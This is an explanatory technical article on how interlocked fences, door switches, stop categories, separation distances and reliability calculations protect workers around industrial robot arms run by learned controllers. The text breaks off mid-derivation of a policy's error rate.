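# Interlocked physical guards as a safety layer for robots driven by learned controllers

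## Robot cells, guards and learned controllers

An industrial robot is a programmable, motor-driven arm that moves parts or tools. Many of these arms are strong and fast enough to injure anyone within reach, and some have killed people, so factories usually put a fence between robots and workers. The fence has a door with a sensor that stops the robot when somebody opens the door, and the robot cannot restart while the door is open. Engineers call such a door an interlocked guard.

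Factories adopted this arrangement for robots that repeat motions a person has programmed. Some newer robots instead run a learned policy, a controller trained on data or by trial and error. The policy turns camera images, joint readings and sometimes a written instruction into motion. Nobody can list in advance every movement such a robot will make. How much protection the fence and door provide depends on how a command becomes a movement and on what each safeguard does.

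### The robot cell

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes four main parts of a robot system. The manipulator is the arm. The controller holds the computers, programs and power supply. The teach pendant is a hand-held unit that a worker uses to move and program the arm. The end-effector is the tool at the wrist, such as a gripper or welding torch. The robot cell is the whole installation, including its safeguards and the surrounding conveyors, worktables, clamps and other machines.

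The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes the same distinction between the arm and the installation. Its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts that share a main title, and ISO revised both in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the bare robot, which ISO regards as only partly completed machinery. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished application, including the workpieces and the task program. A plant that replaces a program with a learned policy has therefore changed the application, even if the arm and the fence stay the same. ISO separates the robot from the application because the danger depends on the use. One robot may handle a hot metal bolt and another a big box of paper tissues. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can safeguard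 a cell without a fence.

The later calculations use an example cell whose figures are invented but ordinary for a mid-sized arm. A six-axis robot running a learned policy picks mixed parts out of bins. It reaches 1.3 m, carries up to 10 kg and moves its tool at up to 2 m/s. A fence with one hinged door encloses it, and it runs 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts a day, five days a week. At full speed the tool covers a distance equal to the arm's reach in 0.65 seconds. OSHA gives 250 mm/s as the maximum speed while a person is inside the cell programming a robot, which is one-eighth of the example arm's top speed.

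### From command to motor

The policy in this cell produces only numbers. They might stand for six joint angles, or for a position of the gripper, and the lower layers of the machine turn them into motion. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots with learned controllers, trace the steps. Below the policy sits a motion controller, which compares the requested joint angles with the measured ones and computes a torque for each joint. A common rule is

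u = K(q* − q) + B(v* − v) + f

where q* and v* are the requested angle and speed, q and v the measured ones, K a stiffness, B a damping factor, and f a correction for gravity, friction or contact. With a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, a joint that lags its target by 0.1 radian gets 50 newton-metres of torque from the first term. The drives, which are power electronics, then feed the motors enough current to produce the torque. The motors are the actuators, the parts that convert energy into movement. Sensors on the joints report the new angles and the loop starts again.

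The layers run at different speeds. In one experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, a learned system chose actions for a robot hand ten times a second, while the position controller beneath it ran a thousand times a second. Many policies also issue a batch of actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some of the batch before the policy uses a new image. If the policy in the example cell plans at 20 actions a second and the robot executes eight of them between images, the robot moves for 0.4 seconds before the policy uses a new image. At top speed, the tool travels 0.8 m in that time.

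The fast inner loop corrects lag and disturbance, but Gao and colleagues note that it cannot correct a mistake about the task. If the policy picks a bad target, a good controller will still move the arm to that target accurately.

### Taught programs and learned policies

In the traditional method of programming a robot, a worker moves the arm through the intended motion and the controller stores a series of positions. ISO's draft vocabulary, *Robotics* (2025), calls the result a task program and distinguishes it from the control program, which defines the robot's basic capabilities and which normally only the manufacturer can alter after installation.

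Taught programs can surprise people too. The programmer may specify only certain positions and leave the route between them to the controller. OSHA also warns of branches that run so rarely that nobody expects them, and of programs that call other programs with different speeds. Still, OSHA regards the motion as predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay constant. An engineer can therefore learn a good deal about how the robot will move later by watching the program run.

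A learned policy has no stored path. Gao and colleagues write it as a probability distribution

a ~ π_θ(· | h, g)

in which a is the next action or chunk, h the recent history of observations, g the task, and θ the numbers that training has set, often billions of them. Training can set them in more than one way.

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, usually by steering the robot, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ until the demonstrated actions become likely. However, a slightly misplaced grasp puts the robot in a situation that no demonstrator showed. Its next action is then a little worse, and the errors can accumulate. A policy may therefore match its demonstrations closely and still fail at the task.

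Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of demonstrations. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The outcome depends on what the designers managed to measure. Gao and colleagues contrast distance, which a computer can calculate from positions, with cleanliness, which needs other evidence. If the reward leaves out people, training does nothing to make the policy keep clear of them.

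Vision-language-action models start from a network trained on images and text and add an output for robot actions. Users can instruct them in ordinary language. Google's RT-2, an early example, followed commands absent from its robot training data, such as placing an object on a particular number or icon. Developers often train such models by imitation and then refine them by reinforcement, so these categories of controller overlap.

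A learned controller's path can change with the position of a part, the lighting or the wording of an instruction, and it can change even when the scene stays the same. The model π0 begins each chunk of actions from random noise and refines it in ten steps, so two runs from the same starting image may do the job in different ways. This matters for safety because watching one run of such a policy shows only one of the paths it may take, whereas watching one run of a taught program confirms its path.

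Retraining is another source of change. It can improve one skill and damage an older one, because both depend on the same learned parameters. In one system that Gao and colleagues review, sixteen two-armed robots sent their experience to a shared store, and each round of training sent an updated policy back to them. The method scored 0.95 across eight tasks, against 0.76 for ordinary fine-tuning, which gives a plant a good reason to retrain often. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with its predecessor on old and new tasks before release. This is sensible, but the comparison covers only the tasks chosen for it.

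*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 broadly trained robot models against 149 industrial criteria, including safety, response time and integration cost. It found their maturity "limited and uneven", and even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Single scores deserve some caution because a language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, although experts checked its reliability. The survey also rates models rather than whole installations, and some learned policies have already done long production runs. A weak score may be as much a reason to put strong safeguards around a model as a reason to wait.

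### Hazard, risk and the order of measures

Machinery safety uses a few everyday words in narrow senses. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard for machine designers, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The moving arm in the example cell is always a hazard, but the risk to a given worker depends on how often that worker can get near it and how badly it could injure them. The standard leaves out damage to property, so a policy that makes the arm smash a bin behind a closed door matters only if this can hurt someone. These definitions remain in force because the successor, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was still a third draft in the summer of 2026.

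ISO tells the designer to start by defining the machine's limits, including misuse that is readily predictable from human behaviour. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, and reduces it where necessary. Throughout, the designer is to assume that a hazard without a protective measure will eventually cause harm.

The measures come in a fixed order, starting with inherently safe design, in which the designer removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine itself. Halving the example robot's top speed would cut the kinetic energy of a 10 kg part from 20 joules to 5, but it would also slow the picking, and a customer who needs the output may refuse. ISO ranks safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then usability and cost. But it calls for the greatest practicable risk reduction, and some hazard nearly always remains.

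The designer then adds safeguards (guards and protective devices) to reduce the remaining risk. Instructions, signs and warnings come next, and they depend on people reading and obeying them. The employer's own measures, such as training, procedures and protective clothing, come last. OSHA notes that this order places most of the burden on the robot's manufacturer and on the integrator, the company that builds the cell, ahead of the employer and the workers.

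### Guards and protective devices

A guard is a physical barrier. ISO calls a guard fixed if it can be opened or removed only with tools or by destroying its fastenings, as with the bolted fence panels of the example cell. A movable guard, such as the cell's hinged door, can be opened without tools. On its own, it protects people only while it is shut.

An interlock also protects people when the guard is open. Together with the machine's control system, an interlocked guard must prevent hazardous motion until it is closed and trigger a stop command if it is opened during motion. Closing it again must permit motion but not start it, because the door may have swung shut behind someone who has walked in.

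A moving robot arm needs time and distance to stop after a stop command, so a quick person might reach it while it is still moving. Guard locking addresses this by holding the door shut until the risk from the motion has gone. The worker requests entry, the robot stops, and then the door opens.

Protective devices, in the usual narrower sense, detect a person without blocking the way. A light curtain, for instance, sends beams across an opening and triggers a stop when something interrupts them. Unlike a light curtain, a strong enough guard can also hold back flying parts. ISO defines protective devices more broadly, as all safeguards other than guards, including interlock switches.

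All of these depend on safety functions, which ISO defines as functions whose failure can immediately increase the risk, such as stopping the robot when the door opens. The term excludes functions that matter only for production, such as maintaining the picking rate.

### Four spaces

The fence's required position depends on where the robot can go. Robot engineers distinguish four volumes of space, and the definitions below follow ISO's draft vocabulary.

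| Space | Extent | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything the moving arm, its tool and the workpiece can sweep | About 1.3 m around the base, plus whatever the gripper and the part add |
| Restricted | The portion of the maximum space that limiting devices keep the robot within | For example, the side towards the bins, with stops that prevent a turn towards the door |
| Operating | The portion of the restricted space that the robot uses for its task | The volume over the bins and the place where it sets parts down |
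| Safeguarded | The space where safeguards are active, usually everything inside the perimeter | The floor area within the fence |

A limiting device can be a mechanical stop, such as a steel stop that blocks a joint, an electromechanical device, or a safety-rated software limit. "Safety-rated" means that the manufacturer has built and assessed the limit as a safety function with a specified reliability. OSHA adds that a limiting device works independently of the control program and the application programs, and that the restricted space includes the distance the robot travels after the device acts.

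Of these definitions, the operating space is the one that learned policies complicate most. An engineer can work out a taught robot's operating space from its task program. With a learned policy, the engineer can record where the arm has been over a day or a thousand picks, but that record does not limit where the arm will go on the next pick. An unfamiliar part or a new version of the policy may send it somewhere it has never gone. The restricted space does not have this problem, provided its limits are independent of the policy and actually hold.

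The same test applies to every other measure in the cell. An engineer can treat the policy as a source of arbitrary commands and check which protections still hold. The policy could send any target its interface accepts at any moment, including when someone puts a hand on the door. Some protections fail this test because they depend on the policy behaving well, such as training that makes it slow down near people or a floor marking that shows where the arm usually moves.

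## How opening a door stops the robot

A worker opens the door of the example cell while the arm is swinging a part across at 2 m/s. The arm must stop before the worker can reach it, even if the policy keeps issuing commands. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides such a safety chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the example cell, a sensor detects that the door has moved, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and the drives and brakes react.

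### From the door to the brakes

A door sensor has an actuator on the door and a position switch on the frame that detects whether the actuator is there. ISO 14119, the standard for these devices, distinguishes five types (ISO, 2024).

| Type | Principle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact, no code | A cam on the door hinge |
| 2 | Mechanical contact, coded actuator | A shaped metal tongue that slides into the switch |
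| 3 | No contact, no code | A proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact, coded actuator | A radio tag and its reader |
| 5 | Trapped key | A key that comes free only when the machine is off, and then opens the door |

A code ties the switch to a particular actuator, which mainly makes it harder to bypass the switch with a spare actuator or a scrap of metal. ISO rates the coding as low for up to nine code variants, medium for 10 to 1,000, and high for more than 1,000.

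Some mechanical switches have what ISO calls direct opening action. Rigid parts, with no spring in between, carry the door's movement to the electrical contacts and pull them apart, so opening the door breaks the circuit even if the contacts have welded together. Contactless sensors have no such linkage, so their makers rely on electronics that keep testing the output.

The signal usually travels over two separate circuits. Both carry current only while the door is shut, so a cut cable stops the robot just as an open door does. A safety relay (a small device made for this one job) or a programmable safety controller compares the two circuits. If only one opens, the device stops the robot and prevents a restart until somebody has dealt with the fault.

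*Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, 1981) describes an accident that shows why comparing two contacts matters. A press was meant to run only when its operators held down all their palm buttons. In October 1967 it cycled while a worker's left hand was under the ram and only the right-hand button was down. Investigators found that a small switch in the left-hand control had a broken case. A second contact in that control, and a device to compare the two, would probably have kept the press from cycling.

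The safety controller's output goes to the robot's protective-stop input, a pair of terminals that the manufacturer provides for safeguards. ABB's IRC5 robot controller has one called Automatic Stop. According to the IRC5 *Product manual*, the input works only in automatic mode, because people who program the robot from inside the cell need other protection.

The robot then has to remove the torque from its motors. In the Siemens example circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, two contactors, which are heavy relays in the motor supply, cut the power. If one sticks, the other can still cut it. Many newer drives instead block the signals to their power transistors. This function, called safe torque off, leaves the drive powered but unable to turn the motor. The joint brakes need current to stay open, and springs clamp them shut without it.

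The electronics account for little of the total stopping time. For a cell with a light curtain across its open side, Ding and colleagues allow 11 milliseconds for the curtain, 4 to 10 for the input module and 15 to 40 for the safety controller, so the stop command is ready within about 60 milliseconds. The robot, a walking humanoid, then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest.

### Stop categories

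IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake under power, and the machine cuts the power once they have stopped. A category 2 stop is the same except that the power stays on.

Cutting power immediately (a category 0 stop) is the fastest way to stop many robot arms. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, a robot with a 3.2 m reach that can carry 450 kg, gives test results with the arm at full stretch, full load and top speed. The base joint took 0.75 seconds and 32.9 degrees to stop in category 0, and 1.19 seconds and 54.3 degrees in category 1. At full reach, the end of the arm would travel about 1.8 m in category 0 and 3.0 m in category 1.

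Those figures depend on good mechanical brakes. ABB's *Product specification* (2025) for the IRB 6760 warns that category 0 distances can vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. A motor without a brake coasts when it loses power, so powered braking usually stops it sooner. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a glossary for the company's drives, tells users to keep everyone out of the machine's zone of operation while the motor coasts.

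The shortest stop is not always the safest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path. An arm reaching into a bin could then hit the side. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it slows down. Gravity can also move an arm that has no power. ABB's *Product specification* (2019) for the IRB 14050, a small single-arm robot, notes that three of its joints may still move slightly after a category 0 stop.

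The weakness of a category 1 stop is that it relies on the ordinary servo drives for braking. Schneider Electric describes this controlled phase as "not safety-relevant". The safety function is the power cut that follows, which on the IRC5 comes after about one second. If the servos fail to brake, the arm keeps moving until the power is cut and the mechanical brakes start to slow it. For the IRB 760, a designer who allows for this failure has to add that second to the 0.75 seconds of a category 0 stop.

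The robot may limit which stop categories the integrator can choose. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces (2022)* reports experiments with three robots. On one, the UR10e, only a fault or the violation of a safety limit could trigger a category 0 stop. Another, a KUKA Cybertech, offered only category 2 and a version of category 1 that keeps to the planned path.

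### When the policy's commands stop mattering

In a category 0 stop, the drives become unable to produce torque a small fraction of a second after the door opens. The policy can keep sending targets after that, and the motion controller can keep computing torques from them, but the motors do not respond. The arm's momentum, the brakes and gravity determine the rest of the motion.

During a category 1 stop that keeps to the planned path, new commands have no effect, but the path may come from the last batch of actions the policy issued. In the example cell, such a batch lasts 0.4 seconds, about as long as the arm takes to brake. The policy's last output can therefore still affect where the arm goes while it slows down, though it cannot delay the power cut. An engineer should assume that the arm may brake along any path inside the restricted space. If the policy sends single targets from an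 outside computer, the controller may have no stored path to follow, and the integrator needs to find out what the robot does in that case.

In a category 2 stop the motors stay powered, so a command could in principle move the arm again. OSHA describes a safety function that monitors the standstill and triggers an immediate stop if the arm moves. Plants accept this because work resumes faster and the contactors wear less, but the safety of anyone in the cell depends on that monitoring.

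A humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, so the robot in Ding and colleagues' cell has no contactors to cut its power. A radio message triggers the stop, and the robot's own balancing software has to bring it to a stand and keep it there, so the stopping chain includes a motion policy. The team interrupted the radio link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. An arm bolted to the floor can lose power and be held by its brakes, and much of the case for the interlocked door depends on this.

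### How far the door has to be from the arm

Since the arm keeps moving after the door opens, the door has to be far enough away that a person cannot get to the arm first. ISO 13855 covers this distance. In the edition of that standard that ISO (2024) published, the separation distance is the minimum between the point where the safeguard acts and the hazard zone. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

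S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the total time from when the sensor acts until the danger has ended. D_DS is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it acts. A hinged door, for instance, opens a few centimetres before its switch responds, and a hand may fit through the gap. Z covers other effects, such as measurement errors or weakening brakes. Older texts combine the allowances into a single term, C.

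With K at 1,600 mm/s, the first term is 800 mm for a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds and 1,600 mm for 1.0 second. The allowances are added to this. The shorter time is realistic for a mid-sized arm. *Safe physical HRI (2019)*, a study of people and robots in a shared workspace, measured 0.1 seconds for its robot to react and 0.43 seconds for it to stop. A person walks 0.85 m in those 0.53 seconds.

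The designer has to measure S from the edge of the restricted space, and can't use the operating space instead if a learned policy controls the robot. In the example cell, the arm reaches 1.3 m, and the gripper and part might add 0.2 m. If nothing prevents the arm from turning towards the door, the door must be at least 2.3 m from the robot's base, plus the allowances. Stops that keep the arm on the side of the bins would let the designer move the door closer.

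T is easy to underestimate. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for their humanoid. Their figures add up to that if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds, the longest delay they list for the link itself. But the watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when messages fail to arrive, allows up to 192 milliseconds. Using that value raises the total to 1.27 seconds and adds about 0.25 m to the distance.

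ISO's approach speeds apply to people aged 14 and over who are walking or reaching, not to running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 800 mm in 0.27 seconds and reach the arm nearly a quarter of a second before it stopped. Where workers are likely to hurry to clear a jam, adding distance or locking the door would be a sensible precaution.

### The longest stop the robot permits

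Stopping time depends on how the arm is moving when the door opens. For one joint, a simple model shows the pattern. A load of mass m at a distance r from the joint has a moment of inertia of about mr². If the joint turns at angular speed ω and the brake supplies a constant torque τ, the stop takes

t = mr²ω / τ

The joint turns through an angle of ωt/2 as it stops. Doubling the load doubles the stopping time. Doubling the joint speed doubles the time and quadruples the angle, and doubling the extension at the same joint speed quadruples both.

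In the example cell, a 10 kg load 1.3 m from the joint moves at 2 m/s, so the joint turns at 1.54 radians per second. If the brake supplies 65 newton-metres, and ignoring the arm's own mass, the load stops in 0.4 seconds after travelling 0.4 m. Adding 0.1 seconds for the sensor, the safety controller and the robot to react gives the T of 0.5 seconds and the 800 mm.

If the engineer had instead measured a typical pick, with the arm half extended and the joint at half speed, the brake would have needed only 0.05 seconds. T would have been 0.15 seconds, and the calculated minimum distance between the door and the hazard would have been 240 mm. With the door at that distance, a worker could reach the hazard zone 0.15 seconds after the door opened. If the policy was swinging the arm at full stretch when the door opened, the arm would keep moving for another 0.35 seconds after that.

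Measuring the actual cycle is defensible for a taught program as long as nobody changes it. *Safe physical HRI* used the highest speed its robot reached during normal movement. A learned policy may not yet have made its fastest or longest reach when it is measured, so the designer must use the worst combination of speed, load and extension that the robot's limits permit.

Manufacturers' stopping data are a starting point. Epson's *Appendix C*, on stopping when a safeguard opens, varies the speed, the load and the arm's extension in steps of about 33, 66 and 100 per cent. Its graphs show the longest stop among the extensions when the stop signal arrives at maximum speed. Stopping times vary widely between robots. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 1200, whose smaller version carries 7 kg and reaches 0.7 m, gives the base joint a stopping time of 0.23 seconds for a category 0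 stop and 0.43 seconds for category 1. A person walks 0.37 m and 0.69 m in those times, compared with 1.2 m and 1.9 m for the IRB 760.

Even stopping figures measured at full speed and full load may understate the worst case. ABB tested the IRB 760 and the IRB 1200 with one joint moving at a time, and its *Product specification* for the CRB 1300 warns that stopping can take longer if several joints move together. Learned policies commonly move all the joints at once. The IRB 6760 document adds that a joint already accelerating when the stop begins keeps accelerating during a short delay. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s and accelerating at 5 m/s² would reach 2 m/s in 0.1 seconds, so the robot may have to brake from a higher speed than it had when the door opened.

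For these reasons, ABB requires a test with the real load, speed and tool, in the robot's actual surroundings, before production starts. A test program brings the joint to maximum speed, the engineer presses the stop button, and software records how long the joint takes to stop and the angle it turns through. Pilz notes that the highest of ten readings must be used for a measured T. The engineer should write the test motion by hand, because the learned policy may never produce the worst case during the test.

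If the resulting distance does not fit into the building, the designer can reduce the worst case, most obviously with a safety-rated speed limit. Halving the joint speed in the example cuts the braking time to 0.2 seconds and the first term of S to 480 mm. *SAFE STOPPING DISTANCE*, part of a robot manual, describes a limit that applies separately to each direction, so that the arm moves slowly only towards the open side. Part 1 of ISO 10218 also lists functions that limit the stopping time or the stopping distance directly. These suit a learned policy well because they bound the quantity that the door's position depends on.

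Faults can also lengthen the stop. To account for a single failure, Epson tells users to add 500 milliseconds and to assume that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. For the example arm, the added time raises T from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds and doubles the distance to 1,600 mm.

OSHA advises employers to recheck stopping performance and safety distances periodically. A heavier gripper or worn brakes can make an old measurement wrong. Retraining the policy does not make the measurement wrong if the designer used the robot's limits from the start and nobody has changed them.

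### When the door has to stay locked

The designer can compare the stopping time, T, with the access time, which is how long a person needs to get from the door to the hazard. If the door of the example cell is 1.2 m from the restricted space, a person walking needs 0.75 seconds, so an interlock without a lock is enough for an arm that stops in 0.5 seconds. With an IRB 760 in the same cell and a category 1 stop of 1.19 seconds, the worker would arrive before the arm stopped. The designer must then place the door more than 1.9 m from the restricted space or fit guard locking. Euchner, a maker of safety switches, puts this choice early in its selection guide for interlocks.

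A locked door opens only after the danger has ended, so the distance between the door and the robot doesn't have to allow for the arm's braking time. This saves a lot of floor space around a large robot. Locking also makes sense if a tool keeps spinning after the arm has stopped.

In many designs a spring holds the bolt and the lock needs power to open, so the door stays shut during a power failure. Someone must still be able to open it in an emergency, and ISO 14119 has rules for the supplementary releases that make this possible.

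The control system can release the bolt after a fixed delay or when it measures that the motors are at rest. A fixed delay has to cover the robot's longest possible stopping time, plus a margin. A standstill measurement adapts to the actual motion, but it must itself be a safety function.

Plants often let the robot finish its current job after a worker requests entry, so that the arm does not stop with a part half out of the bin. The wait has a known length with a taught program, but a learned policy may keep retrying a failed grasp and never reach its resting position. The request should therefore start a timer in the safety controller, which stops the robot if the policy has not finished before the timer expires. The policy can shorten the worker's wait by finishing sooner, but it cannot open the door early.

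### Openings and reaching over the fence

The fixed panels of the fence can stand closer to the robot than the door does because nobody walks through them, but they still have to keep hands away from the robot. A larger opening in a panel lets more of the arm through, so the panel has to stand farther back. ISO 13857 sets these distances and requires 850 mm, roughly the length of an arm, for openings between 40 and 120 mm.

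People can also lean over a fence. The sensor manufacturer Leuze explains that ISO 13857 has two tables for this, which relate the fence's height and its distance from the hazard to the hazard's height. A lower fence has to stand further from the hazard. For a taught robot, an engineer might use the height at which the arm passes the fence. For a learned policy, the hazard can be at any height within the restricted space, so the engineer has to check every height and use the one that requires the highest or most distant fence.

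The example cell also needs an opening for full bins to enter and empty ones to leave. The designer can enclose the conveyor in a tunnel that is too low to crawl through and longer than an arm. If the bins are too large for such a tunnel, the designer can instead put a light curtain across the opening and calculate its distance with the same formula. Ding and colleagues give the reaching allowance for a curtain as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that it reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 mm therefore adds 128 mm. With K at 1,600 mm/s and T at 0.5 seconds, the curtain must stand 928 mm from the restricted space, plus any supplement for Z.

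A bin would interrupt the light curtain as well, so the system needs a way to tell it from a person. The usual method is muting, in which the safety controller ignores the curtain for the few seconds the bin takes to pass. Extra sensors along the conveyor start the muting only if something interrupts them in the order and at the interval a moving bin would. Guards on both sides leave too little room for anyone to walk in next to the bin, and a time limit ends the muting if the bin gets stuck.

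The policy and its task software should have no part in starting the muting. If their signal alone could switch off the light curtain, a wrong prediction that a bin is due would leave the opening unprotected with the robot at full speed.

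## Why the guard does not rely on the policy

An engineer can write the case for the fence and the interlocked door as an argument with five premises:

1. People outside the fence cannot reach the hazard.
2. Opening the door stops the robot in time, by a path that the policy cannot influence.
3. Nobody is inside the fence when the robot starts to move.
4. The guard stays in use.
5. The robot and its load stay inside the fence.

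If all five are true, the robot strikes nobody, whatever the policy commands.

The premises cover every way the robot could hit someone, and none of them concerns how well the policy was trained. The robot can hit a person outside the fence only if the person reaches in, which premise 1 rules out, or if the arm or its load comes out, which premise 5 rules out. A person inside the fence either entered while the robot was moving (premise 2) or was already there when it started (premise 3). Premise 4 is needed because a taped-down switch or a missing panel undoes the others.

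Four of the five premises are empirical claims about factories. We need accident records, surveys and experiments to find out whether people reach past fences, shut themselves in, bypass switches or get hit by flying parts. An engineer can check much of the other, premise 2, by calculation. The stopping distances show whether the robot stops in time, but the engineer still has to check how often the stopping circuit fails and whether the policy can affect it.

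### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the weakest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, according to the guide to the 2015 edition by IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety. A failure is dangerous if it impairs the safety function, as when a contactor sticks closed. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count.

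| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 to 25 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 83 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 to 250 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 to 2,500 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 25,000 years |

The designer chooses the required level by asking how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could still avoid the accident. IFA gives slow movement as a reason a worker might get out of the way. With a learned policy, the designer should count on slow movement only if a safety-rated limit enforces it.

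A performance level depends on more than the failure rate. IFA distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or use of the equipment. For example, a switch wired to the wrong terminal will fail to stop the robot every time, however reliable the switch is. The standard therefore also requires measures against such mistakes, without which the table's figures mean little.

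### Two channels and what they share

Reliable parts alone do not reach level d. Suppose that a single-channel stopping circuit has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, the most that the standard credits to a channel in most designs. With 8,760 hours in a year, its failure rate is

λ = 1 / (100 × 8,760) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is level c. This is also the highest level that IFA gives for a single channel without automatic tests.

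Now suppose that the circuit has two such channels, either of which can stop the robot, and that both are tested once a year. Each has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing between tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 1 in 10,000. In general, the rate of dangerous failures is roughly λ²τ, where τ is the time between tests. Here it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about a hundredth of the rate with one channel.

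The tests matter as much as the second channel, because an undetected fault leaves the circuit with only one working channel. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and ISO 13849-1 assigns typical tests values of 0, 60, 90 or 99 per cent. A relay or contactor that has stuck closed can usually be detected only when it should open, which in the example cell is when a worker opens the door. Where more frequent tests are impractical, IFA cites a minimum for these parts of at least one test a month at level e and one a year at level d. If the policy rarely drops or jams a part, workers may not open the door for weeks, so the plant has to schedule the test.

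Redundancy also fails if one event disables both channels. IFA's examples include dirt, overheating and a short circuit. If 2 per cent of the failures in the calculation above hit both channels at once, they add 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twice the rate from independent failures. At 10 per cent they add 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the circuit drops from level e to level d. To address this, the standard awards points for typical countermeasures, such as keeping the two signal paths apart, and requires a score of at least 65 out of 100.

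In a Category 3 design, no single fault disables the safety function. Category 4 designs must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) offers a more precise calculation with Markov models, which treat the circuit as moving between states such as "both channels working" and "one channel failed". Like the simpler method, these models assume constant failure rates, and ISO leaves users to verify that the assumption fits their system.

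### The stop in the example cell

Suppose that the parts of the example cell's stopping chain have these rates of dangerous failure:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Door sensor | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Safety controller | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Robot's stop function | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Whole chain | 13 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The failure rates add together because the chain fails if any part fails. The total is within level d. At 4,000 hours a year, it gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year, or one in roughly 1,900 years. A company with a thousand such cells should expect one such failure about every two years.

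The robot's stop function contributes more than three-quarters of the total. Even with a perfect sensor and safety controller, the chain would stay at level d, so a more expensive door switch would improve it very little.

A dangerous failure can cause an injury only if somebody opens the door while the fault is present and comes within reach of the arm. Many workers would notice that the arm was still moving, but they would be relying on their own attention, because the door would no longer protect them.

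### Testing a policy to the same standard

Suppose that the plant removed the door and relied on the policy to stop for people. To match the upper limit of level d, the policy would have to make fewer than one dangerous error per million hours. If errors come at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A test supports the claim at 95 per cent confidence if a policy with exactly the limiting rate would get through it without an error no more than 5 per cent of the time:

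e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3.0 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁶, T is about 3 million hours. The example cell would need 750 years to accumulate that many, and a hundred such cells would need 7.5 years. Confidence of 99 per cent would require 4.6 million hours. A single dangerous error during the test would raise the requirement at 95 per cent confidence to about 4.7 million hours. Showing that the policy is as reliable as the example cell's door circuit would take about 23 million hours.

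The classic paper on this difficulty, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), appeared long before anyone proposed learned policies for factory robots. Their retrospective twenty years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that requirements for the most critical software were often near the limit of what anyone could demonstrate, and sometimes beyond it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, gives its table of failure-free hours only in an informative annex.

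A large fleet could collect the hours much faster. Ten thousand robots running 4,000 hours a year would accumulate 3 million hours in about four weeks. However, the hours would have to come from the same version of the policy, and somebody would have to recognise every dangerous error. Even a million hours behind a fence, with nobody in front of the robot, would provide almost no evidence about whether it stops for people. Collecting that evidence would mean exposing people to the robot or finding a convincing substitute.

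### Why a policy has no fixed failure rate

The calculation also assumes that the policy's error rate is constant. This is a fair approximation for a relay. Relays fail from wear, overheating and corrosion, regardless of which part the robot is picking, and manufacturers can test thousands of them. Even so, IFA describes the constant rate as a simplification for parts that wear heavily.

A policy's errors depend on what it encounters. If the robot makes n picks an hour, a fraction pᵢ of them involve situation i, and the policy makes a dangerous error in that situation with probability eᵢ, then the error rate is

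λ = n × Σ pᵢeᵢ

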